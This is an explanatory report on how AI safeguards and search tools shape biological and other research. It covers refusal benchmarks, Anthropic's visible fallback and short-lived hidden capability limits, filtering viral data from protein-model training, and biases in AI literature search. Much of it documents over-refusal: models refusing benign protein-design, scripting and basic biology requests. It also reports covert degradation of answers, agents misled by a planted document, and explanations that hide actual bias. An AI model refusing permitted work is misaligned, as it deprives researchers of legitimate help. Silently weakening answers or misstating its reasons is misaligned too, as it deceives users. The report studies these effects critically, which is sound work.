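Most of the refusals in BioSecBench-Refusal came from safety classifiers that acted before the model started reasoning. Wintermute and colleagues found, for example, that classifiers blocked 40% of the routine tasks they gave GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined another 4%. A classifier that reads only the request can react to the words in it but not to a hazard hidden in a data file. The routine tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". The red-team tasks had been written to avoid obvious terms, although phrases such as "protein expression" remained.

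Wintermute and colleagues also found that the combinations that refused the most routine tasks tended to refuse the most red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. They take this as a sign that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. On its own, the correlation is weak evidence for that, because a generally stricter model would refuse more of both kinds of task whatever it was reacting to. The higher refusal rate for routine tasks is stronger evidence, because safeguards that responded to the actual hazard should have refused red-team tasks more often. The gap between the two rates also widened from BSL-1 to BSL-3 tasks, presumably because descriptions of work on more dangerous organisms contain more alarming words.

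Pathogen names can't fully explain the refusals, because the Claude models in RefusalBench also refused many requests about ordinary human proteins. Weidener and colleagues report that the models refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure, 33.9% of those to design a binding molecule, 48.3% of those to design a sequence, and 83.6% of those to design an enzyme. The models refused all 60 attempts at making a human protein more stable, though these came from only three different requests. Before the test, the team had ranked the eight task types by how directly someone could act on the answer, and Claude's refusal rates mostly followed that ranking. The team could not rule out that words typical of design work triggered the refusals.

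The type of work refused most often depends on which model a laboratory uses. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of requests to write bioinformatics scripts across all three tiers, but only 57% of requests to predict structures. The Claude models were comparatively lenient about scripting. They refused 35% of scripting requests about borderline pathogens, but refused every other type of borderline request.

Refusals of conceptual questions may affect which hypotheses scientists pursue more than refusals of protocols do, because a scientist who is still deciding what to investigate mostly asks how something works. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions more often than other developers' models, which mainly refused practical ones. Most of the harmless questions that the strictest Claude models refused were about subjects closely related to a dangerous one, and few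 were about general biology. Such subjects, which include virology, biosafety and bioweapons, make up 10 of the 24 themes in BioTIER's harmless tier.

Telling a model that the work is legitimate does not necessarily reduce refusals. Weidener's team repeated a quarter of their requests with different background instructions for five of the models. When told that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of benign requests, compared with 41.7% without that instruction, though the sample was only 12 benign requests, repeated five times. Another instruction told the model to decline anything that could plausibly help with biological harm and to refuse when in doubt. With it, Amazon's Nova Pro, which had refused almost nothing, refused 86.7% of the requests across all tiers. A company that builds a research tool on a permissive model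 could make it very strict with a few sentences that the scientists using it might never see.

Safeguards can depend on a model's reasoning about a task instead of the task's wording. LatchBio, one of the two companies behind BioSecBench-Refusal, later ran the benchmark on Grok 4.6 and found that nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning. The model helped to neutralise toxins but would not redesign them, and it detected when a harmless cover story conflicted with the attached file. It was the only model in LatchBio's tests to refuse more than half of the red-team tasks and also answer more than half of the routine ones. It could still have refused nearly half of the routine tasks, so reasoning reduces refusals of legitimate research but doesn't eliminate them.

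Relying on a model's judgement is also risky. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's newest flagship with its biological classifiers switched off. The model refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade DNA screening, although earlier models had refused all of them without classifiers. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. With the normal classifiers on, the system had blocked all such requests throughout, which helps explain why developers keep the classifiers even though they sometimes block vaccine researchers.

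### After the May models

Newer models have replaced those that RefusalBench tested in May, so its figures describe how strict particular products were that spring. Even then, strictness did not steadily rise or fall from one version to the next. On Weidener and colleagues' leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 57% of benign requests at the end of May, a rate between those of Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Two of the three judges had changed by then, so small differences in the scores may not be meaningful.

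A model's behaviour can also change after its release. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, some weeks after their first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while those of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 had fallen by 15 and 12 percentage points. The models' answers to harmless questions had barely changed, so for Gemini, at least, the increase in safety had little effect on legitimate users.

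Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on its Fable 5.1 model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of BioTIER's harmless questions on 29 October (about 54 of 144) and 56.7% on 5 November (about 82). Over the same week, it continued to refuse about 99% of the high-risk questions. SecureBio traced the increase in answers to fewer system-level blocks, and Anthropic said in November that it had continued to reduce false positives from its classifiers.

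Even after that improvement, Opus 5.5 answered far fewer harmless questions than the worst model in the July paper, which answered 76.3%. Over-refusal had therefore become worse among the strictest models, although most other models were steady. A model can refuse most high-risk questions and still answer nearly all harmless ones. Grok 4.7, for example, answered between 97% and 99% of harmless questions while refusing 88.5% of high-risk ones in early October and about 80% a month later. It is less clear whether a developer could get a model to refuse 99% of high-risk questions without refusing more harmless ones, since the last few percent of high-risk questions may be the hardest to distinguish from legitimate work.

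A refusal rate that changes by 19 points in a week is a poor basis for claims about a lasting shift in science. The refusals may still have lasting effects on individual researchers. Someone who ran into them in October and went back to working without the tool, or dropped the question, would have no particular reason to try again in November.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the researcher's blog bede.im, describes a refusal that occurred during actual research. In September, the blogger and his colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked six models to research how saponin, a compound that breaks open human cells, helps remove human DNA from clinical samples so that microbial DNA is easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) all wrote a report.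 The blogger also found the safeguards erratic. An earlier Opus model had refused to explain the basic term *k*-mer, a short stretch of DNA sequence, in the same week that it freely discussed the genomics of dangerous viruses. This is one researcher's experience, but he asked because he needed an answer for his work, not to test the models.

### Who wrote the questions

Each team has an interest in the result, since people who want models to help with more biology have a reason to look for over-refusal. RefusalBench's five authors, Weidener and colleagues, all work at one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and mention that they had met flat refusals on tasks their field considers routine. American Wetware and LatchBio created BioSecBench-Refusal and ran it on LatchBio's own platform. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware on using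 AI for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration."

SecureBio mainly worries that models help too much. It tests OpenAI's models before release, and Sentinel Bio, Coefficient Giving and several AI companies helped fund the development of BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the questions or the analysis. The results do fit these interests, since the two company benchmarks found a lot of over-refusal and SecureBio found little. But all three found Anthropic's models to be the strictest or close to it in the spring and early summer, and it is hard to attribute a finding to bias when teams with opposite concerns share it. Outsiders can check RefusalBench most easily, because its main 141 requests are public. The BioSecBench-Refusal team has understandably published only two of its 107 tasks, since the rest might help someone get a real hazard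 past a safeguard.

All three teams wrote their questions for a test, so the questions are not a sample of what scientists ask. RefusalBench has the same number of requests in each tier, though most biologists presumably work with human proteins far more often than with select agents. Wintermute's team chose routine tasks that look risky, and BioTIER deliberately includes many questions near the boundary between benign and harmful requests. So RefusalBench's 20.0% refusal rate for benign requests does not mean that models refuse a fifth of biologists' legitimate questions.

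Estimating that share requires knowing how often each kind of question comes up. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses half of all legitimate questions that resemble dangerous ones, and no others. If such questions make up 5% of what a plant biologist asks and 60% of what a virologist asks, the model refuses 2.5% of the plant biologist's questions and 30% of the virologist's. The average refusal rate could therefore be low even if the model refuses many questions in one field, which is the kind of loss that would lower *R*.

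Refusals are also the easiest part of the loss to count. In RefusalBench, the models gave incomplete or evasive answers to about another 18% of benign requests, nearly as many as they refused.

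## What happens when a sensitive question gets weaker help?

Researchers can easily notice a refusal, but they can mistake a weaker answer for the best the tool can do, especially if they have never seen a better one. Anthropic's fallback comes with a notice, unlike silent degradation and data filtering.

### Fable's biology rules since June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Fable's classifiers passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8.

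Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. The company said it went further because well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research and because models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that delivers gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

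Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure includes programmers and office workers. A biologist could expect to trigger them most of the time. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a downgrade. By the time the article appeared, Fable was answering the question normally.

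| Date (2026) | Model | Biology requests that fall back | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Most of biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 |
| 7 August | Fable 5, updated | Dual-use requests, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, plus a narrower safety margin | Opus 5 |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Research and development in the life sciences | Opus 5 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | A large fraction of dual-use requests, now with drug design among the examples | Opus 5 |

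A question as basic as "What is protein?" could trigger a safeguard because of the safety margin, the range of very likely benign requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. Anthropic writes rules that separate allowed requests from restricted ones, then trains a classifier on examples based on those rules. The classifier always makes some mistakes, and adjusting it to catch more dangerous questions also makes it block more harmless ones. Anthropic therefore includes a safety margin, partly because people who want to do harm can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

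At launch, the margin covered nearly all of biology. For the August update, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. These changes moved the boundary closer to the dual-use requests.

In August, Anthropic applied the resulting 85% reduction to all biology fallbacks in its tests, but its later *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August description is right and dual-use requests still fell back, they made up at most about 15% of the fallbacks before the update. If the later description is right, the figure doesn't cover dual-use requests. Either way, most of the people who benefited were asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and a virologist may have noticed no difference.

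Later versions kept the same basic rule. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong biology safeguards on Fable and directs biomedical organisations to apply for Mythos. The current help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, but blocked dual-use requests don't count as false positives, so the rate could be close to zero even if the safeguards blocked most virologists. Anthropic charges users for biology requests that it blocks before any answer begins.

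### The price of falling back

The best available figure for what these researchers lose comes from the June launch. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Two equally good models would each be preferred half the time.

If the quality of each model's hypotheses follows a bell curve of the same width, an 80% preference means the average Mythos hypothesis is roughly 1.2 standard deviations better than the average Opus one, and better than about 88% of Opus hypotheses. A researcher would have to ask Opus for about five hypotheses, and recognise the best of them, to have an even chance of matching one from Mythos.

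The 80% figure reflects the judges' taste as well as the quality of the hypotheses. The judges worked for Anthropic, which made both models and did not give the number of comparisons or name the Opus models. The figure exaggerates the gap if the judges just liked how Mythos writes, and understates it if they often couldn't tell a good hypothesis from a bad one, because guessing would pull the result towards 50%. Experiments are a better test. Anthropic's scientists have taken several of the Mythos hypotheses into the laboratory, and an outside group working on the same problem independently supported one, about how a protein in the bacterium *E. coli* works. Anthropic gives no comparable count for the Opus hypotheses.

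The gap also changes whenever Anthropic replaces either model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of agents on scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 24.7% for Fable 5, 29.0% for Opus 5 and 52.6% for Fable 5.1. The first two scores are too close to show which model is better, since each has a standard error of about four points. Fable's scores also include any biology tasks that fell back to Opus 5, which probably lowered them. Still, a researcher whose work fell back to Opus 5 in August may have lost little on tasks like these, but probably lost much more after Fable 5.1 came out in September, even though the biology rules had barely changed.

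Better hypotheses on other subjects could draw effort away from sensitive ones. Suppose a laboratory asks for one hypothesis about a virus and one about an ordinary process in human cells, then pursues whichever looks better. If Fable wrote both, each would have an even chance of being pursued. If the virus hypothesis instead came from a model that loses 80% of comparisons with Fable, its chance would drop to 20%. If the laboratory would have split its effort evenly without AI, *R* for the virus hypothesis is 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 0.4.

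That is much lower than the 0.96 in the earlier example, where the only effect of a fallback model was to save researchers fewer hours. This example is close to a worst case, because laboratories choose projects based on their expertise, equipment and funding, and few would let one AI suggestion decide between two fields. It best fits researchers whose choice is still open, such as a doctoral student looking for a first project.

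An answer from Opus is far better than a refusal from Fable, as Anthropic argues, but a protein designer who loses Fable's help could get a refusal from Opus as well. The Opus models have their own safeguards, and Opus 4.8 had refused 57% of the benign protein-design requests on the RefusalBench leaderboard less than two weeks before it became Fable's fallback.

In its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio recorded refusals but no switch to a weaker model. The outside evidence on Google is mainly refusal rates. These can't show whether a company switches to a weaker model, because an answer from that model isn't counted as a refusal. Researchers know more about Anthropic's fallback to weaker models because Anthropic announces it, but that isn't evidence that its competitors weaken their help less.

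### A limit that users could not see

In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic listed three areas in which the model would fall back: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). It promised to tell users each time this happened. On page 13 of the system card, the model's safety document, Anthropic disclosed a fourth area, "frontier LLM development". This covered work on the most advanced language models, such as the systems that prepare their training data, the infrastructure for training them across many machines, and AI chip design.

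Here Anthropic chose silent degradation instead of fallback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a post written the day after the launch, quotes the passage in full. Anthropic said it could change the user's prompt before the model processed it, shift the model's internal activations while it worked, or add a small set of specially trained weights. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

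Anthropic limited this work because Fable could speed up other AI developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but that rule restrained only customers willing to obey it.

The protests came from people who often disagree with one another. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, warned that it would hold back people who develop AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. Understanding AI also describes a worry that academics could no longer trust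 their own tests of the model.

The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would replace the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding them. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

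*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) raises the most important objection for scientific research, that people can't report false positives they can't see. Users had complained for years when Anthropic's safeguards blocked harmless requests, and those complaints had helped the company make its classifiers more precise. Under the hidden policy, a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had been deliberately limited, had struggled with a hard problem, or had made an ordinary mistake. The company could also have widened the limits without outsiders noticing, and outsiders had no way to check the 0.03% estimate.

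Hidden limits can also discourage people they were never meant for. The post's author spoke to many friends in AI safety research, and almost none of them could tell whether their work would trigger the limits, so they were very reluctant to use Fable. The scientists in Kempner's interviews similarly avoided subjects because they had to guess which ones would cause trouble. The post's evidence comes from one circle of friends over 24 hours, but it means that the limits could affect a tiny share of requests while changing the behaviour of a much larger share of people.

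Making the fallback visible also had a drawback. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers. One commenter under the post had already been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The commenter thought the quality of the work was high and would not have noticed the switch without being told.

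Anthropic had to choose between making a few mistakes that nobody could report and making more mistakes that people could report. For neglected research, the visible mistakes are probably less harmful in the long run, because researchers can see when to try another tool, and their complaints give the company a reason to fix the mistakes. The current visible limits cover only a narrow set of AI development tasks.

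The post's author was puzzled that Anthropic had not hidden its limits on biology too, since secrecy should be just as useful against people seeking help with weapons. One reason may be that Anthropic had run biology classifiers for some time and had nothing as well tested for AI development. The critics learned of the hidden limits from Anthropic's own document, not from bad answers. The secrecy was too brief to show whether researchers would have detected the limits on their own.

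### Subjects missing from the training data

With fallback and hidden limits, the developer knows which requests got weaker help and can count them, as Anthropic did with its 5% and 0.03% figures. Data filtering happens before anyone asks a question, so the developer has no such record and cannot tell users which answers are worse because of it.

The most detailed evidence on the side effects comes from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Several of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. During training, the model learns to predict hidden amino acids.

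The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It trained some models on all the data and others on data with some or all viral proteins removed. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms.

The models took three tests. They predicted hidden amino acids, ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and identified parts of a protein that touch when it folds although they are far apart in the sequence. For the largest model, removing all viral proteins had these effects on the second and third tests:

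| Test | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking mutations (correlation with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect) | Down by 0.124 | Almost unchanged |
| Finding distant parts that touch | Down by 2.8 percentage points | Up by 0.6 percentage points |

On the first test, the widest filter also left performance on non-viral proteins almost unchanged at every size, so researchers who don't work on viruses lost almost nothing from the filtering.

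Virologists lost more as the models got larger. From the smallest model size to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. Fallback has the same drawback, because improvements in the best model mainly benefit unrestricted subjects.

Most of the decline in performance on viral proteins involved viruses that infect humans but are not on the team's list of pathogens of concern. The decline therefore did not track how dangerous the viruses are. Among families with enough test sequences, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's decline in predicting hidden amino acids. On the mutation test, the correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses over six sets of laboratory results, but by only 0.018 over nine sets for the family that includes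 influenza.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that filtering reduced performance most on retroviruses because the unfiltered models were best at them. A filter can remove only ability that a model would otherwise have gained, and models gain the most where scientists have produced plenty of data. If the same holds for chatbots, filtering would weaken their help most on well-studied subjects within the restricted area, including those with large medical research programmes.

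The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls data filtering "effective and selective". The filtering separated viruses from everything else, but it could not separate vaccine work from weapons work, because both use the same proteins.

When the team removed only some viruses, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on the families they had removed. The narrowest filter took out 0.11% of the sequences and the widest 4.8%, about 42 times as many, but the widest increased this model's average error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. A developer that filtered out only viruses that infect humans would therefore get nearly two-thirds of the overall effect on viral proteins, and could do so without affecting most research on plant viruses or the viruses that attack bacteria.

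These numbers come from one family of models, and the team trained each version only once. The models also trained for fewer steps than the ESM-2 models they are based on, and the drop in performance was still growing when training stopped, so a full-length run would probably show a larger drop. The tests measure prediction, and nobody has yet worked out how much a drop of 0.124 would slow a virologist down.

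Developers were filtering biological training data before anyone had measured the effects of filtering this carefully. Maiwald and colleagues mention two well-known cases. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins, and its developers found the same pattern, with performance falling substantially on viral mutations but little elsewhere.

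In the main earlier study of chatbots, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology before training a language model. The model scored poorly on a test of knowledge related to biological threats, but its general abilities were unaffected. Stephen Casper told the University of Oxford (2025) that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". But a test of general ability can miss damage to a small field. If filtering weakened only a model's knowledge of vaccine research, its average score across law, history, programming and all of science would barely change.

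Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that only 1.4% of notable specialised biology tools that are not language models have safeguards of any kind, compared with 95% of frontier language models. The language models mostly rely on filtering requests and answers during use.

Some developers of general models also filter their training data. Maiwald and colleagues cite reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples, and EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the 2025 study, mentions OpenAI's GPT-OSS. When that post appeared, none of the developers that reported safety filtering had described their method, how much data they removed or how the filtering affected the model.

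### Ideas about a field the model never saw

A model could in principle still propose good hypotheses about a subject missing from its training data, since much of science follows from general principles, and the first people to study any subject had no textbook on it. The filtered protein models offer some support. Although they were trained without viral proteins, their ability to rank viral mutations still improved with size, by 36% as much as that of the unfiltered models. Filtering also did more harm to their predictions of how mutations affect a virus's fitness, roughly its ability to multiply, than to their predictions of how mutations affect a protein's stability. Stability depends on physics that all proteins share, so a model can learn about it from plant or human proteins, while fitness depends more on how a virus lives.

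A chatbot's ideas might divide in a similar way. Some people with HIV keep the virus in check without drugs. An assistant that had learned immunology but nothing about retroviruses could suggest that these people's immune cells respond unusually well. It would be less likely to suggest that some of them caught a defective strain that lacks a particular gene, because that requires knowing what the gene does. Each explanation is true of some patients. A researcher who saw only the first kind would still have a sensible list, and couldn't tell from it that another kind was missing.

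Some evidence suggests that strong general reasoning can make up for a lack of specialised training. The Mythos-class models that beat protein models at predicting the assembly of a viral shell had no explicit training for that task. But they had presumably read a great deal about such viruses, so the result shows that a model can apply its knowledge in a new way without showing that it could succeed if it lacked that knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models' skill with one viral family carried over poorly to others. Those models only learn patterns in sequences, though, and a language model that can reason from a textbook's general chapters may do better.

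The missing experiment would ask two language models that differ only in the filter for hypotheses about the filtered subject, then have specialists judge the answers blind. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos and Opus used blinded judging, and O'Brien and colleagues trained models with and without the filter. Combining the two designs would show how much filtering weakens a model's ideas as well as its test scores.

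A research assistant with a search tool can read papers on a subject it never learned. This helps most when the researcher already has a question, such as what a particular gene does. It helps less with proposing hypotheses, because the assistant has to know enough to search for the right thing. In the HIV example, it would find the papers on defective strains only if the researcher mentioned the idea or a broad search happened to return them.

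Trusted access can't restore knowledge that a model never acquired. A developer can switch off a classifier for a vetted virologist, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but a developer that filtered sensitive material out of the training data would have to train a second model on the full data. Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer technique that needs only one training run. The developer confines knowledge of a sensitive subject to a small part of the network during training, and can then remove that part for the public and keep it for vetted users.

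## Do AI literature searches underplay contested hypotheses?

An AI literature search can leave out a hypothesis even when no safeguard has blocked it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that AI search tools favour papers from prestigious authors and journals, let the first documents they read influence what they look for next, and often present only one side of a debate. These tendencies can put a contested hypothesis, meaning one on which informed researchers disagree, at a disadvantage, but they sometimes help it. Hardly any evidence links them to safety training.

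### From question to summary

Suppose a nutrition researcher asks an assistant whether seed oils cause inflammation, a question scientists disagree on. The assistant can leave out a relevant paper or understate its findings at any of five steps.

| Step | What the assistant does | How a contested paper can drop out or lose force |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the query | Turns the question into search terms | The terms come from the mainstream literature, and the paper uses different ones |
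| Retrieval | Fetches matching papers from a database or the web | The database doesn't cover the small journal that published it |
| Ranking | Orders the papers and keeps the top few | Few people have cited it |
| Reading | Opens some papers, searches again and decides when to stop | The assistant stops before opening it |
| Summary | Writes an answer with citations | Its findings shrink to "some researchers disagree" |

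According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), many scholarly AI tools work at their core by taking a list of papers from a database, filtering or ranking it, and showing the user what remains. Deep-research agents repeat these steps several times before they write a report. People usually check such a report by asking whether each cited source supports the claim next to it. But every citation can pass this check even if the agent read an unrepresentative selection of papers, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues point out in *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026).

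Most of the measurements concern the last three steps.

### Ranking papers by reputation

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose papers for their content or their reputation. They gave eight models 250 computer-science questions, each with ten candidate papers, and asked them to pick the best one. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, authors, institutions, venue and citation count. The team then swapped all of these details except the titles and abstracts between famous and obscure papers.

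The models changed their choice in 39.2% of cases. The rate was between 22% and 27% for the three strongest models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) and between 33% and 63% for five small open-weight models.

Some of these changes were probably due to chance, because the team ran each version only once, at default settings that can give different answers to the same question. But chance would not explain a consistent preference for whichever papers looked prestigious. The top tier made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations with its real details, but only 32.5% after the swap. The lowest tier made up 20% of the candidates, and its share of the recommendations rose from 11.8% to 20.2%.

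Telling the models to ignore prestige changed their explanations more than their choices. A strongly worded instruction reduced the share of explanations that mentioned prestige from 31.6% to 7.6%, but the share of choices that changed when the details were swapped fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%. A researcher who judged the tool by its stated reasons would therefore underestimate the bias. A milder instruction slightly increased the bias in the three strongest models as a group.

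The experiment did not involve contested hypotheses, so its relevance to them depends on where their supporters publish. In a pilot with three small models, the journal or conference had the most influence and the authors' institutions had almost none. A disputed idea might therefore do well in a leading journal but would struggle in a preprint, which is where a new or unpopular hypothesis is more likely to appear.

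People also favour famous papers, so a biased tool lowers *R* only if it is more biased than the search it replaces. The evidence on this is mixed. According to Jinadu and colleagues, Algaba and others found that models exaggerate the human preference for highly cited papers when they generate references. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) reports that models preferred highly cited papers, and preferred papers that develop existing ideas to papers that disrupt a field. Yet the papers the models recommended had fewer citations than the field's most important literature.

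### What the agent reads first

Xiao and colleagues studied how the order of search results affects an agent's reading. For each of 36 debate questions, they gave a public research agent a fixed pool of documents, once with the supporting documents ranked first and once with the opposing ones first. They scored each document from −1 to 1 by which side it supported and how strongly.

After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of runs, those two documents supported a different verdict (for, against or neutral) from the full pool. Both runs in a pair began with the same search query, but by the fourth round the queries differed in 64% of pairs.

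These conditions were extreme, because any two documents can misrepresent a larger pool and real search engines don't sort results by which side they support. When two other models searched for four rounds on 200 questions from medical reviews, the order of the studies shifted the average by 0.24. That is less than half as much, but still considerable for a question about whether a treatment works.

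Repeating the search may not reveal the problem. In another test on the medical questions, Xiao and colleagues compared the studies a model chose to read with studies picked at random. For a given question, the model's choices tended to shift the evidence in a similar way each time, with a correlation of about 0.68 across three runs. A researcher who repeats the search with the same model could easily get the same slant and take it as confirmation.

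If the standard view dominates the first results, an agent is likely to keep finding it. Agents can also trust a document too much when it gives a direct answer. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added one misleading document to the material that several deep-research agents used. The share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion rose from 0% to an average of 54.7%. Other models consistently recognised the material as misleading when Zhu and colleagues asked them to check it, so the agents probably failed more because of how they handled evidence during a long task than because they lacked knowledge.

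*DRNOISE* (2026) describes a similar weakness. When a plausible document stated a wrong answer outright, agents did not consistently work out the right one from the underlying records, even on tasks they could otherwise do.

This trust in direct answers could hurt or help a contested hypothesis. A review article's one-sentence dismissal of the idea about seed oils could outweigh a dozen trials with mixed results, and so could a blog post that declares the idea proven.

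### One-sided summaries

*DeepTRACE* (2025) tested finished answers and found that deep-research tools, including those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, gave one-sided answers to between 54.7% and 94.8% of debate questions. Perplexity's ordinary search tool was one-sided on more than 83% of these questions, and more than 90% of its answers sounded very confident. GPT-5's deep-research mode gave one-sided answers to both the "pro" and the "con" version of the same question. If a tool follows the slant of the question in this way, it will give believers in a contested hypothesis plenty of support for it and sceptics reasons to ignore it.

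In November 2026, Ai2 published the results of interviews about AI agents with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Participants worried about tools that reinforce assumptions by retrieving only studies that support a favoured hypothesis, and about confident answers that contain subtle errors. Several checked AI-generated answers against the original publications, which can reveal that a tool misreported a paper but not that it left one out.

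Ai2 therefore suggests that researchers may need to know which sources an agent omitted. A tool such as Asta already ranks its search results before it discards most of them, so it has most of the information needed to list the omitted sources. Ai2 also proposes a benchmark to test whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence, though nobody has built it yet.

The participants came from a network Ai2 had assembled through earlier surveys. Seventeen interviews can show which problems scientists care about, but not how often those problems occur.

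### Hypotheses that people find offensive

Some hypotheses are contested partly because people find them offensive or politically harmful. A developer might train its model to be careful with these subjects even though nobody could use the answers to build a weapon. When Gizmodo gave several chatbots 20 controversial prompts in 2024, many refused to give information that a simple Google search would find. More recent complaints are about evasive answers.

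Stanley's Quillette essay *Artificial Barriers to Intelligence* describes a small test from October 2025. Stanley asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 ten controversial questions nine times each, on subjects including sex differences beyond reproduction, the effects of immigration on social cohesion and the outcomes of colonial rule. The models evaded between 31% and 78% of the questions. When Stanley asked again for a direct answer, they gave one in 39% to 80% of the evasive cases.

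As a comparison, Stanley asked the models to define photosynthesis and state the Pythagorean theorem, and they always answered directly. But nobody disputes these, so the test can't distinguish caution about offence from ordinary caution about an open question. The question about seed oils would be a better comparison, because scientists disagree about it and few people find it offensive. Stanley argues that if the uncertainty were genuine, the models would still hedge after a follow-up question. But models often change their answers when a user insists, so a direct answer on the second attempt may only reflect that pressure.

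Other researchers treat hedging as the correct response. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes an audit for overconfidence. The audit assumes that a well-calibrated model, one whose confidence matches the evidence, will hedge on at least 67% of contested questions, such as those about the effects of seed oils or the collapse of Bronze Age societies. A model that hedges could do well on this audit and badly on Stanley's test.

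Measuring how much a model hedges is easier than judging whether it hedges too much. *Clash of Languages* (2026) scores answers from 1 (a clear position with no caveats) to 5 (so qualified that a reader can hardly find a position). An answer that scores 4 might be right for one hypothesis and evasive for another, so somebody has to compare the answer with the evidence.

Hedging can also make a weak claim look stronger. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots 50 health questions each for an audit in *BMJ Open*. They rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, and eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports that some answers hedged in a way that created a false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, since the researchers wrote questions meant to push the models towards misinformation, as CIDRAP's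 *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains. An assistant that hedges on everything would make well-supported and poorly supported hypotheses look more alike than they are.

The ten statements that US psychologists rated as taboo would make a better test than Stanley's questions, because the survey also recorded how much the psychologists disagreed. Young (2024) reports in *Self-censorship, controversy and taboo in psychological science* that the average belief for six of the statements was close to the midpoint between true and false. These six include the claims that genetic differences contribute to racial differences in intelligence test scores and that workplace diversity often leads to worse performance. The researchers saw little or no scientific consensus on any of the ten.

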